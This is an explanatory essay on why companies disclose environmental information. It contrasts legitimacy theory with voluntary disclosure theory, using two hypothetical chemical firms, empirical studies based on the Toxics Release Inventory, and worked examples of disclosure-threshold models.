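# Legitimacy theory and voluntary disclosure theory: why companies report on the environment

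## The question and its terms

Companies publish a great deal about their effect on the environment, much of it voluntarily. Since about 1980, accounting researchers have tried to work out which companies publish the most, and two schools give opposite answers. Legitimacy theorists hold that a firm reports to keep or regain society's acceptance, so firms under threat, especially heavy polluters, have the most reason to report. Voluntary disclosure theorists, who draw on economics, hold that a firm publishes good news that its rivals cannot easily imitate, so the cleanest firms report the most. Studies have found respectable evidence for both views.

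Two hypothetical chemical manufacturers, Marlow and Denby, are the same size and make the same solvents in the same country. Marlow has spent ten years sealing its plants and releases 50 tonnes of toxic chemicals a year. Denby releases 900 tonnes, has paid two fines for spills and has a residents' group protesting at its gates. Both publish an environmental report every spring. One report is eighty pages long and the other is twelve. Which firm wrote the longer one?

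Denby has an obvious motive to report, since journalists and regulators already watch it and a thick report about new filters and replanted riverbanks may persuade them that it has changed. Marlow also has a motive, because buyers and investors cannot see inside its plants and may take it for an average polluter if it keeps quiet. It can publish its release figures every year, and Denby cannot match them without cleaning up first. Both explanations are plausible and neither requires anybody to lie, so only data on many firms can show which is more common.

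### What firms publish and what they do

Environmental disclosure is what a firm publishes about its effect on the environment. In their review of the field, *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?*, Cho, Maurice and colleagues (2016) count environmental policy statements, descriptions of pollution control equipment and remarks on compliance with regulations as disclosure. They also include financial items, such as spending on environmental equipment and liabilities for past pollution. A paragraph in Denby's annual report about its new wastewater plant is environmental disclosure, and so is a line in its accounts that sets aside money to clean up a contaminated site.

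Environmental performance is what the firm does to the environment, such as Denby's 900 tonnes. Outsiders can seldom observe it directly. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a critical review of performance measures, starts from the premise that companies' own disclosure is the main source of information on their performance. If that disclosure is slanted, measures based on it may be slanted too.

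Some disclosure is compulsory, meaning a law or regulator requires it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires companies to disclose environmental risks and liabilities under Regulation S-K. Pirzada notes in *Environmental disclosure. Evidence from the UK and the US* that the rule largely limits this duty to financially material information, roughly what an investor would need to know. Voluntary disclosure is anything a firm reports that it could lawfully have left out, such as a page on Marlow's website about the water it saves.

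Combining compulsory and voluntary disclosures can change a study's result. Hughes, in *Do environmental disclosures in U.S. annual reports differ by environmental performance?*, compared the disclosures of companies that *Fortune* magazine had named in 1993 as the ten leaders and ten laggards in environmental performance. The laggards made significantly more compulsory disclosures, but the two groups hardly differed in voluntary disclosure. Presumably the law requires a firm with more lawsuits and more contaminated land to report more. A researcher who combined the two kinds could mistake legally required reporting for public relations. The comparison covered at most twenty firms, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

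Both kinds of disclosure can be hard or soft. Hard disclosure is specific enough for an outsider to check, such as "we emitted 310 tonnes of sulphur dioxide against a target of 300". Soft disclosure is too general to check, such as "we are committed to a cleaner future". Papa, Carrassi and colleagues, in *The impact of the EU nonfinancial information directive on environmental disclosure*, describe soft information as easy for a company to mimic. Denby can declare the same commitment as Marlow, but it risks exposure if it publishes Marlow's release figures as its own. Hard disclosure can also be unflattering, since the firm in the first example missed its target.

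Companies publish environmental information in their annual reports to shareholders, and American listed companies also file a yearly form, the 10-K, with the SEC. Many firms now produce a separate sustainability report and put further material on their websites. Managers have more freedom in a sustainability report or on a website than in a regulatory filing, so two researchers who read different documents from the same firm may reach different conclusions about how much it discloses.

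They may also differ over what "more" means. Page count is a poor measure. In *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*, Kim et al. (2026) used large language models to read more than 15,000 disclosure documents published by over 2,100 US companies from 1998 to 2023. Reports became much longer over that period, but on average they also became less specific, less quantitative and more promotional, even though they contained more tables and figures. Thin reports by newcomers explain part of the decline, but firms that had been reporting for years also became less specific and less quantitative. Kim et al. acknowledge that their measures are proxies, since there is no agreed standard for a good report, but the results suggest that length has become a worse guide to openness. Many researchers instead score a report's content against a checklist of topics.

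### One correlation, two predictions

Researchers can score each firm on environmental performance, higher for cleaner, and on disclosure, higher for more. The correlation between the two scores, written *r*, ranges from −1 to +1. It is positive when cleaner firms tend to disclose more, and negative when they tend to disclose less. Voluntary disclosure theorists predict that *r* is positive, and legitimacy theorists predict that it is negative. Much of the empirical research is on whether *r* is positive or negative.

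The sign of a correlation is easy to misread because many researchers measure environmental performance by the tonnes of pollution a firm releases, so a higher number means worse performance. A positive correlation between tonnes and disclosure therefore means that performance and disclosure are negatively correlated, which favours legitimacy theory.

Researchers also need to hold other things equal, which is why Marlow and Denby are the same size. A large company tends to pollute more and publish more because it does more of everything. Researchers who ignored size would find dirty firms writing long reports, whatever the firms' motives.

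The sign matters because it determines what a reader can infer from a report. Suppose that 100 chemical firms are clean and 100 are dirty, and that an investor knows only that a firm's report is long. If 60 of the clean firms and 30 of the dirty ones publish long reports, then 60 of the 90 long reports come from clean firms. The chance that the firm is clean rises from one half to two thirds, so the long report is mildly reassuring. If instead 30 clean firms and 60 dirty ones publish long reports, the chance falls to one third, and the long report is a warning. If clean and dirty firms publish long reports equally often, the chance stays at one half, and the investor learns nothing from the report's length.

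A short report supports the opposite inference. In the first case, only 40 of the 110 firms with short reports are clean, so a short report is grounds for suspicion. In the second case, 70 of the 110 are clean, so a firm that publishes little probably has little to explain.

Whether good or poor performers disclose more also matters to governments. A government that relies on voluntary reporting to push firms towards cleaner production assumes that readers can tell from the reports which firms perform well. If poor performers publish most, the policy may backfire. Cho and colleagues cite Freedman and Patten, who argued in 2004 that such disclosure probably harms the environment, because a firm can publish instead of cleaning up.

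The sign of the correlation between environmental performance and disclosure does not show why firms disclose, however. In 1997 Li and colleagues built a game-theoretic model of disclosure, in which firms and outsiders respond strategically to one another. They tested it on 49 Canadian firms that had faced spills, official orders or prosecutions, and found that the firms more prone to pollute disclosed more. Cho and colleagues place this study well away from legitimacy theory, although its result has the sign that legitimacy theorists predict. A negative correlation is evidence against the simple version of voluntary disclosure theory, but other theories could explain it as well as legitimacy theory can.

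### Two yardsticks: the TRI and the GRI

To calculate the correlation, a researcher needs a number for performance that does not come from the firm's own publicity. In the United States the usual source is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) public register of toxic chemicals released by industrial sites. The EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* traces the register to December 1984, when methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A serious release at a similar plant in West Virginia followed in 1985. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, and Section 313 created the register.

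Reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is compulsory. A site in a covered industry that makes, processes or uses a listed chemical above a set amount must send in a form for that chemical every year. The form covers how much the site released into air, water and land, and how much it recycled, treated or burned for energy. The list now has 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories. Sites report by 1 July, according to the EPA's *TRI Overview*, and anyone can look up the record of any site that has reported since the programme began in 1987.

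The register leaves out some toxic chemicals, some industries and many smaller sites. Congress at first covered only manufacturing. The EPA added seven industries in 1997 and natural gas processing in 2021, so a company's total can jump because the rules changed, even if its plants did not. The figures are also the sites' own estimates, as the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality warns in *EPA Toxics Release Inventory Information*. Strictly speaking, the TRI is therefore itself a form of disclosure. Researchers can still use it as a measure of performance because a firm that pollutes heavily cannot legally decline to report, and because every site fills in the same form.

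To score disclosure, many researchers turn to the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes voluntary guidelines for sustainability reports. According to GRI's *Who we are*, two American non-profit organisations, CERES and the Tellus Institute, founded it in Boston in 1997 with the involvement of the UN Environment Programme. GRI circulated a draft in 1999, tested it with 31 companies and launched its first guidelines in 2000. In 2016 it replaced the guidelines with a set of standards. According to Papa and colleagues, the 2016 environmental standards cover materials, energy, water, biodiversity, emissions, effluents and waste, compliance with environmental law, and the vetting of suppliers. Each topic has a list of indicators that researchers can easily turn into a scoring sheet.

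Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, built their disclosure index from the GRI guidelines. A high score on such an index means that a firm has disclosed a lot, not that it is clean. Denby could earn the points by reporting its 900 tonnes in full. A mention of GRI doesn't guarantee full coverage either, because a company may apply only the standards it selects and say that its report refers to them.

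### Forty years of results

The first researchers to test the relation between environmental performance and disclosure, around 1980, found no statistically significant relation in samples of 40 US firms or fewer. Negative results followed from the 1990s. Patten, for example, reported in 2002 that among 131 US firms, those with worse toxic release records disclosed more in their annual reports. Al-Tuwaijri and colleagues found a positive relation in 2004, as did Clarkson and colleagues in 2008, though the latter also saw patterns of "legitimization" that economic theory could not explain. Since then, several researchers have tried to reconcile the two camps. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) considers which environmental issues matter to a firm's finances, using data on US-listed companies from 2003 to 2016. Dawkins and Fraas proposed in 2011 that the relation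 is U-shaped, with the best and worst performers both disclosing more than the firms in between. If they are right, the correlation could be near zero even though each theory holds for a different group of firms. A long report would then suggest that a firm is not an average performer, but the reader would still have to find out whether it is among the best or the worst.

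## Legitimacy theory

Legitimacy theory came into accounting from sociology and the study of organisations. Under this theory, an organisation is legitimate when the society around it accepts its right to operate as it does. Legitimacy theorists hold that a company can lose that acceptance.

### The social contract

Dowling and Pfeffer (1975), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, defined legitimacy as a match between the values associated with an organisation and the values of its environment. A mismatch threatens the organisation because people can respond with lawsuits, boycotts or hostility. The paper's examples of how organisations seek legitimacy include giving to charity, choosing board members and deciding what goes into their annual reports, which accounting researchers went on to study.

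Many legitimacy theorists describe the relationship between a company and society as an unwritten social contract. As Borgstedt, Nienaber and colleagues (2017) explain in *Legitimacy Strategies in Corporate Environmental Reporting*, a company has no inherent right to the resources it uses, so it depends on society to grant that right, subject to conditions. Denby's neighbours might tolerate its lorries and chimneys in return for jobs, as long as the river stays clean. The conditions can change even if the company doesn't. After the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan, the German utilities RWE and E.ON faced demands to give up nuclear energy.

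A legitimacy gap is the difference between how people expect a company to behave and how they think it behaves. Perception matters because people may not know what happens inside the company's plants.

People also accept companies for different reasons. Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest, as when residents put up with Denby because it employs their relatives. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that the company behaves properly. A company has cognitive legitimacy when people understand it and take it for granted, so they hardly think to question it. Marlow probably has plenty of cognitive legitimacy, and it has little need to report what its chimneys emit if nobody asks.

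### From exposure to extra disclosure

The argument that leads from a dirty plant to a long report has several steps, and any of them can fail.

Pollution threatens a company's legitimacy only if outsiders know about it. In the United States, the Toxics Release Inventory makes it more likely that they will find out. Cho and Roberts (2008), in *Environmental Reporting on the Internet by America's Toxic 100*, describe how environmental groups have used the register to publish the names of the top polluters. Large firms and firms in environmentally sensitive industries attract attention even without such a register.

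Exposure must then lead to pressure on the company. Cho and Roberts list lawsuits by private parties, boycotts by "green consumers" and heavier penalties from government agencies as forms of this pressure. One accident can put a whole industry under pressure, as the 1989 Alaskan oil spill did, according to *Disclosures in Corporate Environmental Reports* (Jupe, 2005).

Managers must also notice the pressure and take it seriously. In *Voluntary social reporting in three FTSE sectors*, Campbell, Craven and Shrives chose sectors by how unethical they thought the public considered them, then studied the annual reports of five British companies from 1975 to 1997. Legitimacy theory seemed to explain the disclosures of some companies but not others. They attributed this partly to distorted perceptions of the threat, which mean that a company may not respond to the pressure a researcher thinks it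 is under.

The last step is the decision to disclose. Cho (2007), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Strategic Use of Accounting Information*, describes it as one way managers try to prevent sanctions that could, at worst, end the firm. If heavy polluters are usually the firms under pressure, this produces the negative correlation between environmental performance and disclosure that legitimacy theorists predict.

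Poor performers also have a reason not to disclose. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* describes a tension between the pressure on them to disclose and their wish to avoid financial repercussions. Legitimacy theorists have to assume either that the pressure is usually stronger or that a firm can choose disclosures that calm critics without alarming investors.

### Why words can replace action

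Outsiders judge a company's legitimacy from what they can see. Denby can therefore narrow its legitimacy gap by changing its plants or by changing what people believe about them, and changing beliefs is usually far cheaper. Suppose new filters would cost $30 million and a thick environmental report $300,000. If the report won a tenth as much goodwill as the filters, it would still win ten times as much per dollar.

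The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations generally adopt structures that society regards as proper, and that doing so brings them legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. Borgstedt and colleagues apply this to reporting, arguing that a company may separate its formal arrangements from its daily work when outside expectations conflict with efficiency. Denby could appoint a sustainability committee while its shift managers run the plants as before. Researchers call a response substantive if the company changes what it does, and symbolic if it changes only how it appears.

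Symbolic responses can backfire. Ashforth and Gibbs, in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation*, warned that an organisation that pursues legitimacy too eagerly may seem to be "protesting too much" and so look manipulative. This puts some limit on how much a polluter can gain by reporting more, though managers may not know the limit until they have passed it.

### Lindblom's four strategies

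In a conference paper of 1994, Lindblom set out four strategies for a company that wants to gain or keep legitimacy. Many accounting researchers still use the list. Denby could follow any of them, and its report would read differently in each case:

- It can change its conduct and tell people about it. "We fitted new filters at both plants in March, and our toxic releases fell from 900 tonnes to 600."
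- It can try to change perceptions while its conduct stays the same. "We meet environmental groups every quarter, and care for the river guides all our decisions."
- It can divert attention to something that people already admire. "Our foundation planted 10,000 trees this year, and our staff gave 2,000 hours to local schools."
- It can try to change expectations, so that people ask less of it. "No solvent plant can operate without some releases, and further cuts would cost 200 jobs."

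Denby pollutes less only if it changes its conduct, but it need not lie in any of the four cases. A company can also use several strategies in one report. Legitimacy theorists don't have to regard every disclosure as spin, since a firm that has cleaned up has good reason to say so.

Readers can find it hard to tell the strategies apart. Borgstedt and colleagues found that RWE promised in its 2007 report to expand its renewable capacity by 4.5 gigawatts by 2012, then later moved the date to 2014 and cut the figure to 4.3 gigawatts without pointing out either change. In 2015 it had 4.2 gigawatts. Someone who read only the 2007 report would have seen a firm commitment.

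To catch such cases, Borgstedt and colleagues followed 284 environmental objectives through 260 reports that 25 of Germany's largest listed companies published between 2000 and 2014. They counted an objective as transparent if the company pursued it consistently until reaching it, or explained any change along the way. About 69% of the objectives met this standard. They then sorted the companies by the number of objectives and the share that were transparent. Six companies set few objectives and followed through on more than 85% of them, which the researchers took as a sign that these companies mostly reported real changes in conduct.

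Borgstedt and colleagues are less convincing about another group, nine companies they labelled "Greenwashers", partly because these companies set many objectives on topics of varying importance. Yet 79% of the group's objectives were transparent, above the average for the whole sample, and a sympathetic reader could see the number and range of objectives as a sign of ambition. The study inferred each company's strategy from its reports, without an independent measure of its pollution. Reports alone probably can't show whether a company is changing its conduct or only its image.

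### Gaining, maintaining and repairing

A company's response should also depend on its situation. O'Donovan (2002), in *Environmental disclosures in the annual report*, distinguished companies that want to gain, maintain or repair legitimacy. Denby would need to gain legitimacy if it opened a plant in a town that had never had one. Marlow only has to maintain its legitimacy, so it can report briefly and watch for changes in public opinion. After a spill, Denby has to repair its legitimacy, often quickly and in front of a hostile audience.

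O'Donovan interviewed senior staff at three large Australian companies. He gave the managers short scenarios about invented firms, including a cosmetics maker that needed to maintain its legitimacy and a refinery that needed to repair it, and asked how likely they would be to choose various wordings for the annual report. He then repeated the exercise with real environmental issues. His doctoral thesis, *Legitimacy Theory as an Explanation for Corporate Environmental Disclosures* (2000), describes the method more fully. The answers supported legitimacy theory, and he also reported which tactics managers were likely to use for each purpose.

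Three companies are a small sample, and a manager's answer about an imaginary refinery may not match what they would do in a real crisis. The interviews are still valuable because they give direct evidence about motive, which a correlation cannot. O'Donovan also narrowed the idea of society's approval to the approval of a company's "conferring publics", the groups it believes can affect its legitimacy. Denby, for example, may worry a great deal about the regulator and hardly at all about people in the next county.

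A company can also approach those groups without publishing anything. *Gaining, maintaining and repairing organisational legitimacy* (2019) is a case study of one foreign affiliate of a multinational in an environmentally sensitive industry. It draws on interviews with 26 people and covers direct action with important stakeholders as well as external reporting. If Denby's managers visit the residents' group and agree to stop night deliveries, they may repair the relationship without mentioning it in the annual report, and a researcher who counts only published disclosure would miss it.

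### The cross-sectional studies

Most tests of the theory are cross-sectional, meaning that researchers compare many firms at roughly the same time.

Patten's 2002 research note, *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, is the standard reference. It compares the environmental disclosures in 131 US firms' 1990 annual reports with their 1988 toxic releases, as recorded in the Toxics Release Inventory. Patten found a negative relation between performance and disclosure, and it was stronger outside the environmentally sensitive industries.

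That last result from Patten may fit the theory well, even though legitimacy pressure should be heaviest on oil and chemical companies. People watch those companies whatever their releases, so an extra hundred tonnes may make little difference to the pressure on them. A furniture maker attracts little scrutiny until someone finds it near the top of a list of polluters.

His design does not separate Lindblom's strategies, however. A firm that released a great deal of pollution in 1988, installed new equipment in 1989 and described it in its 1990 report would count as a poor performer with high disclosure. So would a firm that released as much in 1988 and changed only its reporting. The negative correlation is evidence that heavy polluters disclosed more, but it does not show how many of them had begun to clean up.

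Cho and Patten (2007), in *The role of environmental disclosures as tools of legitimacy*, matched firms by size and grouped them by whether they belonged to an environmentally sensitive industry and whether they were better or worse environmental performers. The performance ratings came from KLD Research and Analytics, which rates firms for investors. They separated monetary disclosures, such as "we spent $4 million on pollution control", from non-monetary ones, such as a description of the equipment. They left out disclosures about litigation, presumably because a firm facing lawsuits has little choice about reporting them.

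The groups differed in their use of monetary and non-monetary disclosure, which a combined total could have hidden. Cho and Patten interpreted the overall pattern as further support for the view that companies use disclosure to legitimise themselves. Other researchers have since reanalysed the comparison with financial controls.

Cho and Roberts examined the question on company websites. They borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the impression people give through their words and the one they give off through their manner. They treated a website's content as its words and its presentation as its manner, and scored the two separately. They checked for 21 content items, such as data on air emissions or a mention of recycling, and 20 presentation items, such as video clips, links and interactive games. A site earned one point for each item it had.

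Their measure of performance was the Toxic 100, a list of the worst corporate polluters in the United States compiled by the Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The institute takes the air releases in the Toxics Release Inventory and weights them by how toxic each chemical is and how many people it reaches. A tonne of a dangerous chemical near a city therefore counts for much more than a tonne of a mild one in a desert. Cho and Roberts formed four groups of 19 firms with similar revenues in 2005 and looked at their websites in November 2006. The mean scores were:

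| | Toxic 100 firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Content, sensitive industries (out of 21) | 5.11 | 3.47 |
| Content, other industries (out of 21) | 5.26 | 2.74 |
| Presentation, sensitive industries (out of 20) | 6.68 | 3.42 |
| Presentation, other industries (out of 20) | 5.84 | 2.37 |

The Toxic 100 firms scored higher in all four comparisons, each time by a statistically significant margin. As in Patten's results, the gap in content was wider outside the sensitive industries, though Cho and Roberts did not test whether the two gaps differed. All the scores were low, and even the Toxic 100 firms covered only about a quarter of the content items.

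Some of the gap in content scores may arise because polluters have more to disclose. Four of the 21 items concern problems such as contaminated sites, including whether the firm has disclosed that it may be liable for a clean-up, and a firm without contaminated land cannot earn those points. Hughes had the same difficulty with compulsory disclosures. Having more to disclose does not explain the larger gap in presentation scores, since any firm can put a video on its website.

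Cho and Roberts also dropped firms whose websites had no environmental information to analyse. The true gap is wider than the table suggests if the excluded firms were mostly clean, and narrower if they were mostly dirty. The comparison firms came from the institute's list of 338 companies with toxic releases, so the "better performers" were companies that polluted less than the worst hundred.

Other researchers have reported similar results. *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found that firms with the most advanced reporting and environmental management practices tended to have higher toxic releases and worse compliance with environmental law. Jupe studied the 200 largest UK companies and found only "some support" for legitimacy theory in their environmental reports.

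### What audiences have to believe

Disclosure can repair legitimacy only if audiences know enough about Denby's pollution to put pressure on the company, but not enough to see that its reassuring report has not reduced the pollution. The Toxics Release Inventory makes this combination hard to sustain, since a resident who can look up Denby's 900 tonnes this year can check the figure again next year.

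Legitimacy theorists could reply in several ways. Campaigners may read the register while customers read the report. People may respond to effort as well as results. Or managers may simply believe that disclosure works. The theory is about why firms disclose, so strictly it needs only this last assumption, although managers would presumably stop believing it after enough reports failed.

In *Securing organizational legitimacy*, Milne and Patten (2002) tested experimentally whether positive environmental disclosures would offset negative ones in investment decisions about chemical firms with toxic waste liabilities. Jupe counts their results as generally supportive of the theory. But investors are a rather different audience from residents who live beside the waste, and the theory is at least as much about residents.

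Legitimacy theory also requires audiences to act on their opinions. *From Judgment to Action* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly assumed that people support the organisations they consider proper. Someone may disapprove of Denby but keep buying its solvents because they are cheap. Boersma, in *Organizational legitimacy and legitimizing myths*, asks why some of the world's largest companies continue to thrive despite misconduct if offending against community values threatens them. One answer is that their efforts to legitimise themselves worked. That may be true in some cases, but a theorist who always gives this answer can be accused of making the theory impossible to disprove.

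### Exposure or poor performance?

The results above leave room to doubt that poor performance drives disclosure. The Toxic 100 measures pollution, but it is also a published list of companies. Cho and Roberts acknowledge that a place on it is more visible than a KLD rating, and they expected this visibility to push firms in every industry to disclose more. The heavy polluters in their study may therefore have been responding to being listed rather than to their poor performance.

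Suppose instead that Denby still releases 900 tonnes but nobody has noticed, and that a newspaper has wrongly accused Marlow of poisoning a lake. If exposure drives disclosure, Marlow will write the long report and Denby the short one, so performance and disclosure will be positively correlated for this pair.

Legitimacy theorists should make the same prediction, because their argument starts from public exposure. The objection therefore weakens the claim that poor performers disclose more, but it does less to weaken the mechanism behind that claim. The claim holds only where public attention falls mainly on the worst polluters. That is plausible in the United States, where campaigners turn a public register of pollutant releases into rankings, but less so in a country where nobody publishes such data.

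If public exposure drives disclosure, a long environmental report indicates how closely people are watching the company and is only indirect evidence that it pollutes heavily. To separate the effects of exposure and pollution, researchers would have to measure exposure separately, perhaps by counting newspaper articles, and then compare firms with equal coverage but different levels of pollution. If the dirtier firms still disclosed more, pollution would affect disclosure beyond the attention it attracts.

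## Voluntary disclosure theory

Legitimacy theorists start with a company that outsiders are already watching, whereas economists who study voluntary disclosure start with one that knows more about itself than outsiders do. These economists try to work out when such a company will publish what it knows, and what outsiders should conclude when it publishes nothing. If Marlow keeps quiet, for instance, investors may price it as an average solvent maker.

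### Why silence counts against a firm

Suppose firms in an industry are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a cleaner firm is worth more because it faces fewer fines and clean-up bills. Each manager knows what the firm is worth, while investors know only the range. A manager can either publish the value with proof or publish nothing, and wants the highest share price today.

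If nobody publishes, investors pay the average, 50, for every firm. The manager of a firm worth 80 loses 30 by keeping quiet, so she publishes, and so does everyone else whose firm is worth more than 50. The silent firms are now worth between 0 and 50, and investors pay only 25 for each. Managers of firms worth 25 to 50 then do better by publishing, which lowers the price of the rest to 12.5. The most valuable silent firms keep publishing until only a firm worth 0 has nothing to gain from it.

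Economists call this unravelling. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, traces it to papers that Grossman, Hart and Milgrom published in 1980 and 1981. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a short proof that does not depend on the range or on equal likelihood. Investors pay the same price for every silent firm, equal to the average value of the silent firms. Unless those firms are identical, the best of them is worth more than the average, so its manager would rather publish and the silent group cannot last.

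Under these conditions Denby would gain nothing by hiding its 900 tonnes, because investors would assume the worst anyway. Real companies withhold a great deal, however. To explain this, theorists have mostly proposed that disclosure is costly, or that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent firm has anything to disclose.

### When disclosure is costly

In 1983, Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, *c*. At some firm value *T*, a manager doesn't mind whether she publishes or stays silent. If she publishes, the firm is left with *T* − *c*. If she stays silent, investors pay the average value of all firms below *T*, which is *T*/2 in the example. Setting the two equal gives *T* = 2*c*.

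With a cost of 10, the threshold is 20. Firms worth less than 20 stay silent, and investors pay 10 for each of them. A firm worth 20 ends up with 10 whether or not it publishes. A firm worth 15 would have only 5 left after publishing, so its manager prefers to stay silent and get 10. The silent firms are worth 10 on average, so investors do not overpay for them as a group, but investors cannot tell a firm worth 19 from a firm worth 1. At a cost of 25, half the firms stay silent, and at 50 nobody publishes.

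In this model, disclosure leaves firms as a group worse off. If none of them ever published, their average price would be 50. If disclosure costs 10, four fifths of them pay for it, and the average firm ends up with 42. Smith points out that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Without such a commitment, Marlow's manager pays for the report every spring because investors would otherwise price Marlow with the worst firms. Residents and regulators may benefit from the information, but the calculation leaves this out.

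Part of the cost of disclosure is the expense of producing and checking the figures. Verrecchia considers the loss of proprietary information, which rivals could use, arguably the most compelling cost. For example, detailed release data might help a competitor work out how Marlow's sealed process runs. Smith explains that whether this cost arises depends on whether a firm's good news is also good news for its competitors. Competitors may concede some of the market if Marlow's report shows that it is years ahead, but if the report shows that a cheap technique works for everyone, they may copy it.

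A common criticism of the model is that it assumes every firm pays the same cost, whatever it discloses. That seems doubtful for pollution. Publishing a figure of 50 tonnes takes Marlow some staff time, but publishing 900 tonnes could also bring Denby a lawsuit. If worse news costs more to publish, heavy polluters have even more reason not to disclose, and the positive correlation between performance and disclosure should be stronger.

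### When outsiders cannot tell what the firm knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not change the firm's future earnings. One explanation, which Jung and Kwon developed further in 1988, is that a manager may not have the information and cannot prove that she lacks it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent, because investors cannot tell them from managers with no news.

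Take 100 firms worth between 0 and 100, as before, and suppose that each manager has a 50% chance of knowing the firm's value. The 50 uninformed managers have to stay silent, and their firms are worth 50 on average. Informed managers stay silent if the firm's value lies below the threshold *T*. A firm exactly at the threshold must be worth what investors pay for a silent firm, so

*T* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *T*²/200) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *T*/100).

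The numerator adds up the value of the silent firms, informed and uninformed, and the denominator is the proportion of firms that stay silent. The equation reduces to *T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, whose positive solution is about 41.4. Roughly 21 of the 50 informed managers therefore stay silent, and their firms are worth about 20.7 on average. Together with the 50 uninformed firms, they form a group of 71 worth 41.4 on average, twice the average for the informed silent firms alone.

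The more likely outsiders think it is that the manager is informed, the less she can withhold. If the chance that she is informed rises to 90%, the disclosure threshold falls to about 24. If outsiders are certain that she is informed, it falls to 0 and every firm discloses.

Smith argues that managers clearly have the information in many settings, so costs more likely explain their silence there, and that Dye's explanation suits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at unknown times. Environmental information includes both kinds. Denby cannot credibly claim not to know about this year's toxic releases if it has just reported them to the EPA, but it can plausibly claim not to know what it will cost to clean the soil under a plant that closed in 1974.

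### An economic model in which polluters disclose more

*Corporate Disclosure of Environmental Liability Information* (Li, Richardson and Thornton, 1997) models the disclosure of such clean-up liabilities as a game between a firm, the stock market and outside stakeholders who can impose political costs on the firm. The firm discloses whatever maximises its share value, net of the political costs it expects. Because outsiders cannot be sure that managers know the size of a liability, or even that it exists, firms can plausibly withhold bad news. They disclose liabilities up to a certain size and withhold larger ones.

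The researchers derived three hypotheses. A firm is more likely to disclose if it is more prone to pollute, if outsiders know more about its liabilities, and if it runs less risk of political costs. The first hypothesis looks odd in an economic model, but the example above suggests how it could hold. Suppose investors think there is a 50% chance that Marlow has assessed its old sites, and a 90% chance that Denby has, because inspectors have been there after each spill. Marlow's managers can then hide the worst 41% of possible results, relative to what investors expect of the firm, while Denby's can hide only the worst 24%, so Denby is more likely to disclose even though it is the dirtier firm.

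Li and colleagues selected their 49 firms from Ontario environment ministry records, and the data supported all three hypotheses. Cho and colleagues report that in 2000 Bewley and Li found the same negative relation between performance and disclosure among 188 Canadian firms. All 49 firms in the earlier study had faced spills or official action, so we can learn from them how polluters differ, but not much about a firm as clean as Marlow.

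Economists can therefore explain either sign of the correlation, so researchers need a different test to distinguish the two schools. They could use the hypothesis about political costs. If the public becomes less tolerant of pollution, Li and colleagues expect companies to disclose less, because an admission would do them more harm. Legitimacy theorists expect companies to disclose more, because the legitimacy gap has widened. Both predictions could be right about the same firm. In the same year, it might publish a longer chapter on river restoration and become vaguer about its liabilities, and a researcher who measured only total disclosure would miss both changes.

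### Only true statements

In the models of Verrecchia and Dye, a manager can withhold information but cannot lie. Smith calls such disclosures hard information, and suggests that an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit might keep them truthful. Verrecchia finds the assumption reasonable where audited accounts can later confirm what a manager said, but less reasonable for statements about the future. The models fit a tonnage that Denby also files with the EPA, but not a promise to be "a leader in sustainability by 2030", because no one can show today that the promise is false.

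A true statement can also be vague. Marlow and Denby could both truthfully say that they release less than 1,000 tonnes a year. Verrecchia describes models in which investors assume the worst that such a claim allows. They would put both firms at 999 tonnes, so Marlow would quickly publish its exact figure. Unravelling then happens with vague figures as it does with silence, provided investors are that sceptical. If managers can make false claims without penalty, investors can trust them only partly, and only when the managers' interests are reasonably close to their own.

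Verrecchia and Dye also assume that managers want only to maximise the current share price. Verrecchia calls this perhaps the thorniest problem with the early work, since shareholders would do better to forbid disclosures that cost money and raise the price only briefly. In its defence, he notes for example that a manager may leave soon or the firm may be about to sell new shares. But a manager with this aim never volunteers bad news, and real managers often do. Smith cites estimates by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often managers forecast bad results. A manager may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for keeping quiet. Either motive could lead Denby to publish a bad figure even if it did not care about social approval.

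### Good news has to be news

The theory does not predict that firms already known to be clean will disclose more often than others. Smith shows that in Dye's model, the chance that a firm discloses does not depend on its average value if values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The same is true of the equally likely values used here. If everybody knows that each firm in a group is worth between 100 and 200, the threshold moves from 41.4 to 141.4, and informed managers disclose as often as before. Investors already expect more from these firms, so managers still have reason to withhold values that are low for the group.

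Marlow has no extra reason to publish its pollution figures if everybody already knows that it is clean. The theory therefore predicts a positive correlation between environmental performance and disclosure only when outsiders do not fully know that performance. Yet many researchers measure performance with the Toxics Release Inventory, which anyone can look up.

Clarkson (2012), in *Environmental Performance, Economic Performance, and Environmental Disclosure*, a lecture at Victoria University of Wellington, offers an answer to this difficulty. The register records past pollution, whereas a voluntary report can reveal how the firm manages environmental matters and how committed it is to protecting the environment in future. Researchers can then treat the low releases as a clue to a commitment that investors cannot see directly. This answer is reasonable, but outsiders find statements about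 commitment and strategy the hardest to check, so the theory has to rely on such statements where its assumption of truthfulness is weakest.

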